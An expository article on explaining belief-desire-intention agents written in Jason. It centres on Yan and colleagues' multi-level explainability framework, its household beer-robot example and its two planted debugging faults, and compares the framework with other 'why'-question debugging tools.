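# Explaining BDI agents to developers, designers and end-users

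## What a BDI agent is and who needs its behaviour explained

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that selects its actions by reasoning over explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is information, possibly false, that the agent holds about the world, itself or other agents. A goal is a state the agent has committed to bringing about. A plan is a stored recipe for reaching a goal or reacting to a change, and an intention is a plan the agent has adopted and is carrying out. These terms come from psychology, but here they name data structures. For example, "the agent believes the door is open" means that its database contains an entry recording the door as open. Explaining what the program did does not require deciding whether it could believe anything in a richer sense.

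A BDI agent acts on goals and beliefs that are stored in its memory and labelled as such, so someone who asks why it acted can get an answer in much the same terms people use to explain each other's behaviour. This makes BDI agents attractive to anyone interested in explanation. How well this works depends on what the agent records and who is asking.

### From a theory of intention to a program

The BDI model goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, which is about practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. The survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, describes two steps in his account. The agent first deliberates, choosing which state of affairs to bring about, given desires that may conflict. It then uses means-ends reasoning to decide how, usually by adopting a ready-made plan.

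Bratman also argued that intentions have their own role and do not reduce to beliefs and desires. In his example, quoted in Michael Wooldridge's lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, a person's desire to play basketball this afternoon has to compete with his other desires. Once he intends to play, the decision is settled, and he will normally just play when the afternoon comes.

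Two computer scientists turned this into software. Rao and Georgeff (1991) built a logic in which intention has the same standing as belief and desire. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, then defended the three components on engineering grounds. Their main case was OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. Such a system needs a stored picture of wind and traffic, since no single sensor reading covers them, and this picture makes up its beliefs. It also needs some representation of its objectives. These are its desires, and they may be incompatible: landing one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 may not fit with getting the most out of the runway. (Later authors mostly write of goals, meaning those desires that do not conflict and that the agent has committed itself to.)

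A program can't work out the best action afresh at every moment, because the calculation takes time and the wind changes meanwhile. A program that recalculates after every change has little time left to act, but one that never recalculates will keep following a schedule that has become impossible. Rao and Georgeff's compromise is to store the current choice, called the intention, and reconsider it only when something significant happens. In OASIS, the agent that ordered the landings kept to its schedule until it believed either that every aircraft had landed or that the next one could no longer make its assigned time. A change in the wind alone did not make it recalculate, although classical decision theory would have required it to.

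Rao and Georgeff call this single-minded commitment. A blindly committed agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments, while an open-minded agent can drop its commitments when either its beliefs or its desires change. So someone who asks why an agent kept doing something may be asking about its commitment strategy, which no single belief or goal will explain.

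The logic behind BDI agents uses a possible-worlds model. Each world is a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent, and there is one tree for each possible state of the environment. An aircraft in OASIS, for example, has one tree for each possible wind velocity at a given point on its route. The trees that the agent considers possible are its belief-accessible worlds. Pruning the branches on which the aircraft misses its desired arrival time gives the desire-accessible worlds. Keeping only the best remaining branches, judged by criteria such as fuel consumption, gives the intention-accessible worlds. This ideal architecture requires proof procedures that are not computable, so the systems that Rao and Georgeff built store only current beliefs, a library of plans, and stacks of adopted plans.

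### A Jason plan and the reasoning cycle

Jason is a programming language for BDI agents, together with the interpreter that runs it. The official Jason tutorial includes an agent named Bob that starts with no beliefs and no goals. Its program consists of two plans. The first gives the agent the goal of saying hello once it comes to believe that Bob is happy:

```
+happy(bob) <- !say(hello).
```

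The second is the recipe for saying something, whatever the word may be:

```
+!say(X) : not today(monday) <- .print(X); .wait(500); !say(X).
```

This second plan has all the parts of the format. The trigger, which is the event the plan responds to, comes before the colon. The plus sign marks an addition and the exclamation mark a goal, so `+!say(X)` matches any new goal to say something, represented by X. The context condition, between the colon and the arrow, is what must be true of the agent's beliefs for the plan to be applicable. Here, the agent must have no belief that today is Monday. The steps come after the arrow: print the word, wait 500 milliseconds, and adopt the same goal again. The first plan has no context condition, so it is always applicable, and its trigger is a new belief instead of a new goal. Programmers write fallback behaviour as plans that respond to the failure of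 a goal, using `-!` in place of `+!`.

The interpreter runs the program by repeating a reasoning cycle. Suppose another agent sends a message that Bob is happy.

1. The interpreter perceives: it collects sensor readings and messages, among them this one.
2. It updates the agent's beliefs. It adds `happy(bob)`, and the addition counts as an event.
3. It picks one event from the queue of those still waiting for a response.
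4. It looks for plans whose trigger matches the event and discards any whose context condition fails. The first plan survives.
5. It adopts an applicable plan as an intention (by default the one that comes first in the program).
6. It acts, by executing one step of one intention.

The first plan has one step, the goal `!say(hello)`. Executing this step only adds a new event to the queue. On the next cycle, the interpreter finds the second plan, checks that the agent has no belief that today is Monday, and places this plan on top of the first one within the same intention. Then it prints "hello". An intention is therefore a stack of plans for a hierarchy of subgoals, as de Silva and colleagues describe it. If the agent had believed that today was Monday, no plan would have been applicable and the goal would have failed.

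Putting this into English takes careful wording. The condition `not today(monday)` is true whenever the agent lacks the belief that today is Monday, so an agent with no information about weekdays will go on printing on a Monday. "It printed because it was not Monday" may therefore be false even when "it printed because it had no belief that it was Monday" is true. The word "achieved" can also mislead, because Jason treats a goal procedurally, as something to do. The interpreter counts the goal as achieved once its plan has run to the end, whether or not the world matches the goal's name.

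### Reading reasons off the agent's state

One can explain why the agent printed "hello" by reading down its stack, without having to infer the reasons from its behaviour. The print step belongs to the plan for saying hello, which was applicable because the agent had no belief that it was Monday. The goal of saying hello came from an earlier plan, which the agent adopted because it had come to believe that Bob was happy.

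Rao and Georgeff noted in 1995 that a designer can specify a system in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions without giving it data structures that correspond to them. They included such structures in their own architecture partly because identifiable beliefs, desires and intentions are useful when a system has to communicate with people or other software.

A learned model has no such correspondence built in. A neural network that had learned to greet happy people would store that disposition in numerical weights that no programmer wrote. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) already complained that common learning techniques produce opaque content. Researchers have since found ways to extract some of what a network represents, but they need experiments to discover what a BDI interpreter can look up. This advantage is limited to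 the BDI program itself. If a learned image classifier supplies the percept that Bob is happy, the resulting belief is explicit but the grounds for it are still opaque.

An explainable agent needs a log because its current state may no longer contain the reasons for an action by the time someone asks about it. Rao and Georgeff's interpreter ends every cycle by dropping the desires it has satisfied and the intentions it can no longer realise. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which the log preserves the agent's earlier mental states and actions, and an algorithm selects from it the beliefs and goals to report.

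The hard part of explaining an agent's action is selecting which facts to give. In an example from Sado and colleagues, a boy opens a window, and one can explain this by a belief (he thought someone was outside) or by a goal (he wanted to see who it was). Both explanations can be true. An explanation of Bob's greeting could cite even more facts: the belief that Bob is happy, the missing belief about Monday, the goal, the plan that produced the goal, the message and its sender, and the number of the reasoning cycle. Listing them all would be accurate but nearly useless, and the architecture contains no rule for choosing among them.

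Knobe and Malle report that people most commonly explain intentional behaviour by citing reasons, meaning the beliefs, desires and valuings behind the act. For example, they might say that a man ran away because he thought there was a bear in the room. Philosophers call this everyday practice of explaining behaviour by mental states folk psychology, and it gives some reason to expect that people with no training in programming will understand BDI vocabulary. But the finding is about how people explain other people's behaviour, so it doesn't show whether they want a program explained in the same way, or whether the explanation of a given act should cite a belief or a goal. Researchers had to test these questions on human subjects, using training and kitchen agents.

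### What an explainable agent should be able to do

Langley and colleagues use the term explainable agency for the general ability of an autonomous agent to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them, which they say has four requirements. The agent must explain the choices it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered and what it expected of each. It must report which actions it carried out, in whatever detail suits the occasion, and relate them to its inferences, goals and plans. If events departed from the plan, it must explain the departure and its response, and on request what it would have done in other circumstances. It must express all of this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities familiar to people. To support these abilities, they want the agent to have representations suited to explanation, an episodic memory that records what it considered, chose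 and encountered, and a way to search that memory to answer questions. In 2017 they knew of no work that met all four requirements.

A BDI agent with a log partly achieves this. The architecture provides the familiar vocabulary, and the log serves as a simple episodic memory. The agent is less able to explain its choice of plan. Langley and colleagues have in mind agents that construct their plans by search and can compare the expected results of each option. The Jason agent above chooses from recipes that a programmer wrote beforehand. It can report which recipes were applicable, but it stores no expectations about them, and the programmer may be the only one who knows why a recipe contains a particular step.

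Langley and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could have these abilities and still give poor explanations. They want people to rate the explanations for clarity and suitability. As a more objective measure, they also want to test how well people can predict what the agent will do next.

### Developers, designers and end-users

In Langley and colleagues' main example, a supervisor debriefs a military robot after its mission. Most software involves a wider mix of people. In *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three roles, based on the uses earlier researchers had found for explanations.

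Developers write the program and want to find and repair its faults. They ask why a plan failed, or why the agent executed a particular action when its behaviour was wrong but nothing crashed. They need a full account of the agent's inner workings, in the terms of the language they program in.

Designers decide which agents a system has, what goals those agents pursue and what messages they exchange. They want to check the agents' behaviour against that design and the requirements, and they may have to discuss the behaviour with clients or draw up new requirements. A designer asks why an agent had a goal, or why it took an action given what it believed, and details of the code distract from these questions.

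End-users did not build the system and want to understand an outcome. They ask about the application, such as why the delivery did not come or why the machine refused.

Rao and Georgeff describe no explanation facility in OASIS, so the following example is invented. Suppose the wind over Sydney shifts and OASIS leaves the landing order unchanged. A developer will want to know whether the new wind reading reached the agent's beliefs. A designer who meant the agent to keep to its schedule as long as the next aircraft could land on time will want to confirm that it did so for that reason. The traffic controller needs to know that the next aircraft can still land on time. All three are asking about the same behaviour, but an answer that satisfies one could be useless to another. Yan and colleagues therefore propose describing a single run to developers in terms of the programming language, to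 designers in terms of the BDI model, and to end-users in terms of the application. These audiences are defined by role, and one person can move between roles. For example, an engineer who validates a finished system against its requirements wants the end-user's description.

Sometimes the right explanation for an end-user is that a rule forbade the action they expected. A norm is an explicit statement of what an agent must, may or must not do, which the agent is able to violate. A "staff only" sign on an unlocked door is a norm, unlike a lock, because people can ignore it. An obligation is a norm that requires something, such as returning library books within two weeks. A sanction is a negative response to violating a norm or a positive response to complying with one, such as a fine for late borrowers or longer loans for punctual ones. In agent programming, an organisation is an explicit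 structure of roles, shared goals and norms within which several agents work. In a library, for example, librarians and borrowers have different obligations. The BDI model has no separate component for norms, sanctions or organisations, and de Silva and colleagues exclude architectures with obligations from their survey because such architectures go beyond Bratman's original concept. A BDI agent therefore needs some addition, or at least a convention for storing norms among its beliefs, before it can give a norm as the reason for its behaviour.

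## A robot refuses a beer: one run described for developers and for designers

Yan and colleagues develop their framework on a toy program from the textbook on Jason, in which a household robot brings its owner beer. When the owner asks for one, the robot fetches a bottle from the fridge and hands it over. If the fridge is empty, it orders more from a supermarket. It also applies a daily limit on consumption, set in the story by the Department of Health. The owner and the supermarket are also Jason agents, but the explanations mostly concern the robot, especially the moment when it refuses the owner a beer.

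### The robot's program

The robot begins with the belief that the limit is ten beers, and a rule (with simpler variable names here) defines when the owner has had too much:

```
limit(beer,10).

too_much(X) :- .date(Y,M,D) &
               .count(consumed(Y,M,D,_,_,_,X), N) &
               limit(X,Max) & N > Max.
```

The condition before `:-` holds whenever everything after it holds. To evaluate it, the interpreter looks up today's date, counts the beers the robot has recorded for that date, and compares the count with the limit. It repeats this calculation each time it checks a context condition containing `too_much(beer)` and never stores the result as a belief. Names beginning with a full stop, such as `.count`, refer to internal actions, which run inside the agent, whereas external actions, such as opening the fridge, change the agent's environment.

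Two plans matter for the refusal (shortened here, with a comment after each double slash):

```
+!has(owner,beer) : available(beer,fridge) & not too_much(beer)  // when to deliver
   <- !at(robot,fridge); open(fridge); get(beer); close(fridge);  // fetch the bottle
      !at(robot,owner); hand_in(beer); ...  // bring it over

-!has(owner,beer) : too_much(beer) & limit(beer,L)  // when to refuse
   <- .concat("The Department of Health ...", M);  // compose the apology
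      .send(owner,tell,msg(M)).  // deliver the apology
```

The first plan delivers a beer, checks that the owner has it, and adds a `consumed` belief with the date and time. The second plan, marked `-!`, runs if the goal fails. A third plan orders more beer, but it is not applicable while there is beer in the fridge. If the owner has had too much, the first plan is not applicable either, so the goal fails and the interpreter runs the second plan, which composes and sends an apology.

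The rule uses "greater than", so `too_much(beer)` becomes true only when the count reaches eleven. The robot will therefore hand over an eleventh beer, and at the twelfth request it will apologise that it may not give more than ten. An explanation must include the count for a reader to notice this mistake in the rule.

### The same refusal in two narratives

For developers, Yan and colleagues give a narrative of twelve lines. Put into plainer English, it runs:

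1. Reasoning cycle 11 starts.
2. A message arrives from the owner: `has(owner,beer)`.
3. The robot creates the goal `has(owner,beer)`.
4. The interpreter lists the plan options. There is only one, the refusal plan, with its context condition and steps in full.
5. The interpreter selects that plan.
6. It creates intention 59.
7. The internal action `.concat` finishes.
8. A new reasoning cycle starts.
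9. The robot sends the owner the apology.
10. The internal action `.send` finishes.
11. The interpreter removes intention 59.
12. It removes the goal "because the goal is achieved".

The designer's narrative is shorter:

1. The robot adopts the goal `has(owner,beer)` from the owner.
2. It cannot accomplish the goal, because it has no applicable plan.
3. Intention 62 has to manage this failure, using the plan `too_much_beer`.
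4. The robot tells the owner `too_much(beer)`.

The second list, for designers, leaves out the reasoning cycles, the text of the plan and the assembling of the message, which a designer doesn't need. Other differences are unrelated to abstraction. The intention has a different number in each list, so the lists are illustrations rather than two views of one log. The designer's version includes the fact that no plan was applicable, which the developer's version omits. The developer's version ends with the robot achieving the goal that the owner has a beer, even though it has just refused to bring one.

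That last line is accurate in Jason's procedural sense of "achieved", because the apology was a plan for the goal and it had run to its end. A developer who knows Jason will read the line correctly, but it would mislead almost anyone else.

In an earlier version of the framework, described in *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (2023), the agent spoke in the first person at this level, using sentences such as "I no longer believe in [belief]". Yan, Burattini and colleagues hoped that readers would put themselves in the agent's place, as they do with other people. By 2025 the sentences were impersonal.

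### What makes up a level

Yan and colleagues write a level of description as a triple:

Lⁱ = ⟨Eⁱ, bⁱ, ρⁱ⟩

The index i is 0 for the implementation level, 1 for the design level and 2 for the domain level, which describes the run in the end-user's terms. Eⁱ is the set of events that can occur in a narrative at level i. The mapping function bⁱ takes an event and returns the events one level down that it stands for. The explanation function ρⁱ (rho) takes an event and returns the events that explain it, always from the same narrative, so someone reading the designer's narrative can follow an explanation without looking at the code.

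Both functions return a set that may have several members. For ρ the set may also be empty, since a sensor reading, or a goal that the programmer wrote into the agent, needs no further explanation. For b it may be empty only at level 0, which is based directly on the log, and every event at a higher level must have at least one event beneath it. Yan and colleagues deliberately leave open what counts as a cause. Whoever defines a level decides which of its events explain which, and the quality of the explanations depends on that decision.

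The implementation level has 26 types of event, which follow the steps of Jason's reasoning cycle. They cover percepts and messages, changes to the beliefs and the plan library, and the progress of goals, intentions and actions. For example, "Select Plan" lists the options for a goal with their context conditions and steps, and "Plan Selected" records the choice. The design level has 12 types, covering beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. A goal can be new, achieved, dropped or failed. Each type has a template sentence, and the software fills in its gaps from the log.

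At the implementation level, only goals serve as explanations. Given an event, ρ⁰ searches back through the narrative and returns the nearest "Goal Created" event with the same intention number, or the empty set if there is none. So the goal `has(owner,beer)` explains the action `get(beer)`. Applying ρ⁰ again can explain a goal itself. For example, the goal of being at the fridge explains a movement, and `has(owner,beer)` explains that goal. Yan and colleagues note that the previous step in the plan, `open(fridge)`, could also explain `get(beer)`, but they preferred goals to emphasise their importance in Jason.

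The design-level function, ρ¹, uses more kinds of link:

| Event to explain | What explains it |
|---|---|
| New Intention | the New Goal that the intention serves |
| Action Executed | the New Intention whose plan contains the action |
| Intention Accomplished | every Action Executed in its plan |
| Intention Failed | the Action Failed in its plan |
| Goal Achieved | the Intention Accomplished for that goal |
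| Goal Failed | the Intention Failed for that goal |

No separate event explains new beliefs, new goals or dropped goals. Any reason appears in the sentence that reports the change, as in "cannot be accomplished because there was no applicable plan".

Yan and colleagues also give ρ¹ as a formula, but it does not quite match these links. In four of the six cases, it compares an outcome with a beginning. For an accomplished intention, for example, it collects the actions whose originating event is the "Intention Accomplished" event. But an action's originating event is always a "New Intention", so the formula would collect nothing. The table gives the links they evidently meant.

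The mapping function matches patterns in the log. Take the intention to deliver a beer. The log contains a "Plan Selected" event, with the delivery plan and its goal, and later an "Intention Created" event, with the number 1. Other events may come between the two, but both must occur, and in this order. When the second has occurred, the software adds an event to the designer's narrative: a new intention, int-1, for the goal `has(owner,beer)`, using the plan `bring_a_beer`. In symbols:

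b¹(New Intention) = {Plan Selected, Intention Created}

The plan and the goal in this sentence come from the first event, and the number comes from the second. The sentence leaves out the plan's context condition because the template has no gap for it.

The other mappings work the same way. An executed action at the design level stands for three logged events: the creation of an intention with that action as its current step, the triggering of the external action, and its completion. A new belief may stand for a percept followed by the addition of the belief.

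The mappings printed in the paper do not cover the whole refusal. The robot sends its apology with `.send`, an internal action, and Yan and colleagues keep only external actions at the design level because they regard internal ones as details of the technology. By that rule the designer would never see the apology. The prototype displays it as an executed action, so it presumably applies another rule that the paper does not give. Another mapping turns the removal of a finished intention, followed by the removal of an achieved goal, into a "Goal Achieved" event. If one applies it to the last two lines of the developer's narrative, the designer will read that the robot achieved `has(owner,beer)` through the intention with which it refused the beer. The designer's narrative in the paper ends before that point.

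### Do the two levels agree?

A developer and a designer who ask about the same action should not get answers that come apart. Yan and colleagues therefore require explanations at different levels to be consistent. Suppose that, at the design level, y explains x. Take any logged event u beneath x and any logged event v beneath y. Then v must be among the events that explain u:

if y ∈ ρ¹(x), u ∈ b¹(x) and v ∈ b¹(y), then v ∈ ρ⁰(u)

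They do not test their own functions against this requirement. Doing so takes only the definitions above, and the functions fail.

At the design level, the new intention int-1 explains the executed action `get(beer)`. At the level below, the intention corresponds to two events, "Plan Selected" and "Intention Created". The action corresponds to three: the creation of the intention, the triggering of the action and its completion. To meet the requirement, ρ⁰ must return the selection of the plan and the creation of the intention when given the triggering of `get(beer)`. But ρ⁰ only returns "Goal Created" events, so none of the six pairs of action event and intention event meets the requirement. Following a chain of explanations doesn't help, since every link leads to another "Goal Created" event.

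The explanations of failed intentions and failed goals break the requirement for the same reason. Two more links involve "Intention Accomplished". The paper gives no mapping for it, so nobody can test those links, and the omission itself breaks the rule that a higher event must have something beneath it.

Only the link from a new intention to its goal can pass. It passes for the beer because that goal has only one event beneath it, "Goal Created". The mappings have no pattern for a goal that arrives by message, so the software treats it like a goal with no source, and the prototype's line about the new goal doesn't mention the owner. When a goal comes from a belief or a larger goal, the mapping puts more events beneath it, and this link fails too.

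The designer learns that the robot took the beer because of an intention with the plan `bring_a_beer`, and the developer learns that it did so because of the goal `has(owner,beer)`. Both explanations are true, and the designer reaches the same goal one step later. Oddly, the developer gets the less detailed explanation, even though the developer level is supposed to be the complete one.

An obvious fix is to have ρ⁰ return the selection of the plan and the creation of the intention along with the goal, since the log contains all three. That would still not satisfy the requirement as written, because the creation of the intention lies beneath both the action and the intention and so would have to explain itself. The requirement probably needs loosening too, for example to say that some event beneath y must explain some event beneath x.

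Yan and colleagues offer ρ⁰ only as an example. In a 2026 summary of the work, they call it a "first trivial" function and say they chose a different kind of function for the design level to show how flexible the framework is. But the consistency requirement removes much of that flexibility, because deciding what explains what for designers also determines much of what must explain what for developers.

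### The belief that made the plan applicable

When a user asks the prototype why the robot sent its apology, the answer is the intention `int-62`, for the goal `has(owner,beer)`, using the plan `p__3`. (The plan has no name in the code, so this label appears where the designer's narrative above has `too_much_beer`.) The chain stops one link further back, at the new goal `has(owner,beer)`, so the final explanation for the refusal is the robot's goal of the owner having a beer.

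The event that records the failed search for a plan is not on this path, because no link in ρ¹ leads to a dropped goal. A designer can find the event by reading the whole narrative, but the only reason it records is that no plan was applicable. It does not include the condition that failed. The designer could guess that condition from the name `too_much_beer`, but not from `p__3`.

The explanation of the refusal doesn't include the belief behind it. Yan and colleagues introduce explanation functions with an example in which a goal and a belief together explain an action, but the ρ¹ they define never returns a belief. The designer's narrative has separate lines for beliefs, and the line for a new goal can name the belief that triggered it. Neither shows which belief made a plan applicable. Yan and colleagues comment that the robot declines "due to its current beliefs", but they know this from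 the program, since the explanation contains only the intention.

Part of this would be easy to fix, because the log already contains the context condition of every plan option. The template for a new intention could include the condition of the plan the interpreter chose. The designer would then read that the robot adopted the refusal plan because `too_much(beer)` held.

Explaining that condition is harder. The interpreter calculates `too_much(beer)` but does not store it, so no event marks the moment when it became true. The log can contain eleven separate additions of a `consumed` belief, spread over the day, and perhaps the initial belief about the limit. An explanation could cite just the condition, which is short. Listing the eleven beliefs would be tedious, but it would let a careful reader notice that the robot served one beer too many.

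*AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, presents an alternative for Jason that does return beliefs. Its explanations consist of goals, beliefs and preferences between plans, each with the time at which it contributed to the action. The beliefs include the context condition of the chosen plan and the failed conditions of plans that come earlier in the program, since Jason would have run one of those earlier plans if it could. The explanation for the apology would include `too_much(beer)`, because it is in the context condition of the chosen plan.

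The explanations can be long. In Winikoff and colleagues' example, a cleaning robot picks up some garbage, and their program explains why with five goals and three conditions. One of the conditions is the reason most people would want to hear, that the robot believed there was garbage where it stood. The program can also expand a rule into the beliefs behind it, but only if the rule is simple and all its premises are stored beliefs. A rule that involves counting, like the one for too much beer, does not seem to qualify, so the explanation would probably stop at `too_much(beer)`. Their system is at an early stage, and for the example they translated the Jason run by hand into the form that the explainer needs.

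### The prototype

Yan and colleagues' software consists of a logger, a narrative generator and a web dashboard. The logger extends the part of the Jason interpreter that holds an agent's beliefs, plans and intentions, and the part that handles its perception, actions and messages. A developer attaches the logger to an agent in the system's configuration file without adding anything to the agent's program. Every agent therefore produces the same kind of log, regardless of what its programmer thought worth recording. The logger keeps the full history in memory before writing it to files, which suits short runs. Yan and colleagues did not intend the prototype for large or long-running systems.

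The code repository *Domestic robot example*, by yan-elena, contains the beer robot with the logger already set up. After a run, the user loads the log files from their folder into the dashboard. The narrative generator extracts the events, applies the mapping function and fills in the sentences. The user then picks an agent (owner, robot or supermarket) and a level, and reads the resulting narrative. A filter lets the user follow a single goal or intention from beginning to end. For some events, the user can also open an explanation that shows the earlier event that caused them.

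All of this happens offline, so nobody can question the robot while it works. The answers can also be less specific than the run was. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks about the action `move_towards(P)`, and the answer is an intention for the goal `at(robot,P)` using the plan `p__6`. Because P is a variable for a place, the answer doesn't show whether the robot was going to the fridge or back to the owner.

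The dashboard cannot answer questions about something that did not happen. The owner would naturally ask why the robot did not bring the beer, but the narrative has no such event to select. The user has to ask instead why the robot sent the apology, which is possible only because the programmer had the robot send one. The dashboard also treats each agent separately, so a user who wants to see how the owner's requests led to the robot's actions has to line up two narratives by hand.

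The prototype covers the implementation and design levels. The domain level, for end-users such as the beer drinker, has been proposed but not built, and the 2026 summary still lists it as future work. Yan and colleagues had not tested the tool on users when they published it. Their evidence that it helps is a set of worked examples, including two faults they planted in the robot's code. They point to earlier research suggesting that people understand explanations in BDI terms, but that research does not cover the choice between levels, which is new here. A study might find that designers prefer the developer's narrative because it contains the context conditions.

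### Could the design level describe other agents?

The designer's narrative contains no Jason constructs, so it could in principle work with a different technology. Another BDI language would need a new set of implementation events and a new mapping from them to the design level. The higher-level events could stay the same, though Yan and colleagues expect complications in practice.

They also suggest, more ambitiously, using beliefs, goals and intentions as the design vocabulary even for agents that have no BDI interpreter. They call this layer a "cognitive neck", after a 2024 paper by Ricci and colleagues on the "cognitive hourglass", in which one small vocabulary forms the neck between many technologies below and many applications above. In 2025 this was openly speculative. The 2026 summary states without qualification that the framework can be mapped to agents built on large language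 models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. In *Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi-Level Explainability of Multi-Agent Systems*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues extend the framework to organisations and envisage the same mapping for groups of such agents and for agents trained by trial and error. None of these papers constructs a mapping for either kind of agent.

If a language model controlled the beer robot, a developer could log the text it receives at each step, the text it produces, the commands it issues and their results. These logs would provide a set of implementation events, but mapping the events to beliefs and intentions would be difficult. Jason logs "Belief Added" when an entry goes into the belief base, which the interpreter consults when it selects a plan. A language model's input may include the sentence "the owner has had eleven beers" without that sentence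 affecting the output. The model may also write that it will refuse because of the daily limit. This looks like an intention with a reason, but the model might have refused even without the limit, for example because its training made it reluctant to serve alcohol.

The formal definitions alone would not catch such a mistake. They require each design-level event to have at least one logged event beneath it, and almost any sentence in the log could serve. The consistency requirement is more demanding because it needs an explanation function at the bottom. For Jason, Yan and colleagues can take that function from the rules that define what the interpreter does next. No comparable rules connect a phrase in a language model's input to a command in its output, so a developer would have to establish the connection by experiment, for example by deleting the sentence about the eleven beers and running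 the model many times to see whether it still refuses. With the Jason robot, the result is predictable from the code. If one of the eleven `consumed` beliefs is removed, the robot will fetch a beer as long as there is one in the fridge. Even if the language model did stop refusing, this would show only that the sentence mattered in that situation, not that the model has a stable belief which it also uses when, for example, it decides how much beer to order.

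A BDI agent that contains a language model is easier to explain than an agent that consists only of a language model. If the model writes plans and a BDI interpreter runs them, the log still correctly records which plan ran and under which condition, but it cannot record why the plan has those steps. Winikoff and colleagues warn that generated plans may be harder to trace because they lack a stable symbolic structure. Their own explanations depend on a trace of time-stamped beliefs, the plans the agent adopted and the steps it executed. An agent that consists only of a language model produces no such trace unless someone adds a component to record it.

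A weaker reading of the proposal seems more defensible. Yan and colleagues trace the design level back to Allen Newell's "knowledge level" of 1982, which describes a system by its knowledge and goals and assumes that it will use its knowledge to pursue its goals. Such a description can predict behaviour well whatever is going on inside the system, and a designer may well find it useful for an agent built on a language model. But it is then a hypothesis that the agent's next action may refute, while "Plan Selected" in a Jason log records something the interpreter did. If a dashboard used the same sentence for both, a designer could not tell whether they were reading a hypothesis or a record.

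## Two planted faults: explanations for debugging

To show how their narratives could help a developer, Yan and colleagues introduced two faults into the beer robot's program, each by commenting out a single line. For each fault, they ran the robot and presented the console output alongside the implementation-level narrative. One fault makes an action fail, while the other causes strange behaviour without producing an error.

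### Taking a beer from a closed fridge

The first missing line is the step that opens the fridge, in the plan for delivering a beer:

```
//open(fridge);
get(beer);
```

The robot goes to the fridge, tries to take a beer and fails. The console shows the action `get(beer)`, then a message that the robot failed to achieve its goal, then a dense printout of the current intention. The annotations `code(get(beer))`, `code_line(22)` and `error(action_failed)` in the printout identify the failed step and its line in the program, so Yan and colleagues' comment that the output doesn't mention the reason for the failure is slightly unfair.

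The narrative has three relevant lines: the robot triggered `get(beer)`, the action failed, and the interpreter removed the goal for that reason. This is far easier to read than the console message, although it omits the line number. It also depends less on the programmer's foresight. The console message appears only because the robot's program includes a catch-all failure plan that prints it, whereas the logger records the failure of any external action.

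Neither output explains why `get(beer)` failed. The rule that nobody can take a bottle from a closed fridge is in the environment, a separate program that simulates the house, and the logger records only the agents. The environment can return an error message with a failed action, but here the message is empty (`error_msg("")`). The same three lines could appear if the fridge were open but had no beer. Yan and colleagues treat the causes of failed actions as out of scope, partly because the agent itself may not know them.

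The developer must already know that the fridge has to be open. They can then search the narrative for `open(fridge)` and notice that it is missing, or read the full text of the selected plan and see that it closes the fridge without first opening it. Asking the dashboard for an explanation would not help, because at this level it would return only the goal `has(owner,beer)`.

### Ordering beer that has already arrived

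When the beer runs out, the robot orders five bottles from the supermarket. Another plan responds to the delivery, and the second fault is in that plan:

```
+delivered(beer,_Qtd,_OrderId)[source(supermarket)] : true
   <- //+available(beer,fridge);
      !has(owner,beer).
```

The disabled line would have added the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Without it, the robot returns to the goal of bringing its owner a beer, still has no belief that any is available, and orders five more. The next delivery triggers the same plan, and nothing in this code stops the cycle.

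This time the console is little use. It shows the robot moving towards the fridge, the supermarket delivering five beers, a message about the time, and the supermarket delivering five beers again. The narrative is much more useful. In reasoning cycle 146, it lists the only plan available for `has(owner,beer)`, whose context condition is `not (available(beer,fridge))`. From this, a developer can see that the robot ordered beer because it had no belief that there was any in the fridge.

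The developer still has to work out that the robot should have had this belief by then, and that the delivery plan should have added it. The narrative can't show this, because it records when beliefs are added or removed but not when an expected addition fails to happen. It also lists only the plans that were applicable, so it omits the plan for fetching a beer and the condition that ruled it out. As before, the developer finds the useful fact by reading the narrative, not by asking for an explanation. If the developer asked why the robot had sent the order, the answer would again be the goal `has(owner,beer)`.

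In both examples something is missing from the program, and the developer finds it by comparing a record of what happened with their idea of what should have happened. The narrative makes that comparison easier, and much easier in the second example. How much time it saves is unknown. Yan and colleagues planted the faults themselves, knew where to look, and printed only the relevant lines from logs that run to at least 146 reasoning cycles.

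### Asking a program why

There is better evidence for tools that let programmers ask questions about a run, though it comes from ordinary programs. Andrew Ko and Brad Myers built the Whyline, which lets programmers select something the program did and ask why it happened, or ask why something else did not. Winikoff (2017) summarises their results in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*. Among users of Alice, a programming environment for beginners, the Whyline cut debugging time by a factor of eight. Novice Java programmers with the Whyline were about twice as fast as more experienced ones without it. On a larger Java system, significantly more of the Whyline users managed to fix the program.

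Hindriks (2012), in *Debugging is explaining*, proposed the same kind of questioning for agent programs, apparently without knowing of the Whyline. He argued that finding the cause of a defect requires explaining the behaviour that revealed it. He worked with GOAL, an agent language whose rules mostly pair a condition with a response. In GOAL, an answer to "why did you do that?" is made up of the condition of the rule that applied and the action's precondition, which must be true for the action to succeed. Hindriks gave his definitions in English and, as far as Winikoff could tell, had not implemented them.

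Winikoff supplied formal definitions and an implementation for a small language close to Jason's. He starts from the idea that a run contains many moments when something else could have happened. An earlier moment of this kind explains a step if a different outcome there would have meant that the agent did not take the step. A step may have dozens of explanations, so the debugger returns the nearest and lets the programmer ask "why?" about that one in turn. The questions end at the goal the programmer gave the agent.

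Take a step S that the agent performed at time N as part of a plan π, which it had selected for a goal t at an earlier time N₀. In slightly simplified notation, Winikoff's answer is:

why(S, N) = posted(t, N₀) ∧ selected(π, N₀) ∧ succeeded(S₁) ∧ … ∧ succeeded(Sₖ)

Here S₁ to Sₖ are the steps that precede S in the plan. The agent performed S because it had the goal, chose this plan for it, and completed all the earlier steps. It chose this plan because the plan's context condition held and every earlier plan for the same goal either was not applicable or had already failed. This explanation shows the programmer the belief that made the plan applicable, which the explanation functions of Yan and colleagues never return.

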